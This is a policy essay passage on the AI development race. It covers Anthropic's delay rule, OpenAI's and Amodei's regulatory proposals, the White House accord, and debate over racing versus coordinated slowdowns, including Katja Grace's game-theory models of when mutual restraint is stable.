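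A company can withhold a model from customers while using it to build the next one, and this internal use matters more to whether friendly or unfriendly AI arrives first. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public from February to June, and Amodei said the company probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. Anthropic now says it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. The rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which work counts, so the rule's effect depends on the company's judgment, at least until outside evaluators can check it. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

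These delays are real but short. When effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a six-week delay is enough to offset a need for about 37% more compute. Offsetting a need for ten times as much would take about ten months. No leading developer has yet held back for that long, or shown that it would accept second place.

Companies could slow down much more together than one could alone. A company three months ahead of its nearest American rival would keep its lead unless it needed more than about twice the computing. If all the American companies slowed together, they could draw on their lead over China instead. By Amodei's figures, that lead is six to twelve months, which would cover a need for about four to fifteen times the computing. Followers who learn from the leaders' models might slow down too, or they might hurry to take advantage.

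The law may prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down together, because such an agreement could look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal, according to the fuller Chinese version of UA.News' article. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's November essay. They want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improve. They did not say what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Amodei's proposal includes licensed auditors and a regulator able to block dangerous models.

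The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than either proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of these milestones limits how fast companies may develop AI. Auditors could still help indirectly, since companies are more likely to slow down if they can see that their rivals have.

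Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, but the rise is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the delay, because an index was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. In its prospectus, the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

### Winning the race or calling it off

People who agree about the danger disagree about how to respond. The Singularity Institute's early plan was to build friendly AI before anyone built unfriendly AI. If someone will eventually skip the work of making AI friendly, and the first AI permanently decides the outcome, then building friendly AI first is the only protection. Scott Alexander accepts a version of this argument. If someone worked out how to align AI, he would want everyone to use the solution, and failing that, he would want the people who had it to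 win the race.

In December 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions since the field's early days, criticized the early safety movement for racing to build a friendly AI. A commenter who agreed with him argued that even if friendly AI must come first, trying to build it isn't necessarily the best plan. The commenter said that OpenAI set out to ensure that general AI benefits everyone, then drifted into wanting to build it itself. The early institute, by the same account, kept its research closed, trusted nobody else with superintelligence, and had a plan that would probably have ended by taking power from some governments. Rivals who learned of such a plan would have had good reason to hurry.

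A defender of the old aim replied that racing to solve alignment is different from racing to build a superintelligence and hoping it turns out well, since a race can also mean going as fast as possible without trying to beat anyone. On this view, both bans and research are needed, because even the best government action only provides more time, and the lasting solution has to be technical. Both sides supported restrictions, so they disagreed in practice about priorities. The distinction is fair, but it is harder to maintain in a company that needs a leading model to pay for its safety research than in a mathematics department.

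Anthropic tries to avoid the problem with a strategy it calls a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this clever but objects that Anthropic also races to superintelligence in order to set the example, which encourages others to race too, when it could set the example from second place.

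In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why people who were willing to attempt a perfectly good superintelligence thought that slowing down a technology was too ambitious. The world holds back valuable technologies quite often. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures barely pursue human cloning, even without a formal agreement. The economic forces behind AI are unusually strong, and a country gives up less by banning cloning than by banning its best software. But her examples show that people don't build everything that is useful and possible.

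She also doubts that the situation is an arms race. In her simplest version, two players each own 10 units and can pay 1 unit to build a weapon. A lone builder takes everything the other owns. If both build, each has just wasted 1 unit. Building is always the better choice, which is what makes an arms race so hard to leave. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. The expected results for one player become:

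| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player does not build | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. If the probability of disaster is p, a player whose rival builds gets −1 − 10p by building and −10 by abstaining, so building is better if p is below 90%. A player whose rival abstains gets 9 − 20p by building and 0 by abstaining, so building is better only if p is below 45%. When p is between 45% and 90%, mutual restraint is stable once both players have it.

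Grace warns that the numbers are invented and that human extinction would be far worse than a loss of 10 units. If the loss is 100 units, building against a rival who abstains stops being worthwhile at about 8% instead of 45%. The 90% threshold stays the same because one builder is as dangerous as two in this game, so a player whose rival is certain to build gains nothing by abstaining, however terrible the disaster. In reality, a second racer probably adds to the danger by making the first one hurry, so abstaining would look somewhat better than it does in the game.

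Racing may be the wrong choice even against a rival determined to race. Grace built another model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, the rival spends everything on speed, full caution means certain defeat, and unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The other side still does best to put everything into safety, because it is less dangerous for the rival to win with a half-safe machine than for either side to win with an unsafe one. This result depends on the rival using the safety research, which a hurried company would be most likely to do if the research took few resources to apply and was already built into its training software.

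The usual reply to Grace is that a slowdown would mostly restrain careful developers. If only they obey, careless companies gain ground, and unused hardware accumulates for whoever breaks the rules. Alexander argued in an Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) episode that safety measures would have too small an effect to decide a race with China. A long halt is different from a measure such as an audit, and the objection has some force against a halt that binds only one company or country. It has much less force against rules that cover every developer near the frontier, and there are few of these to find because frontier training requires very large data centers.
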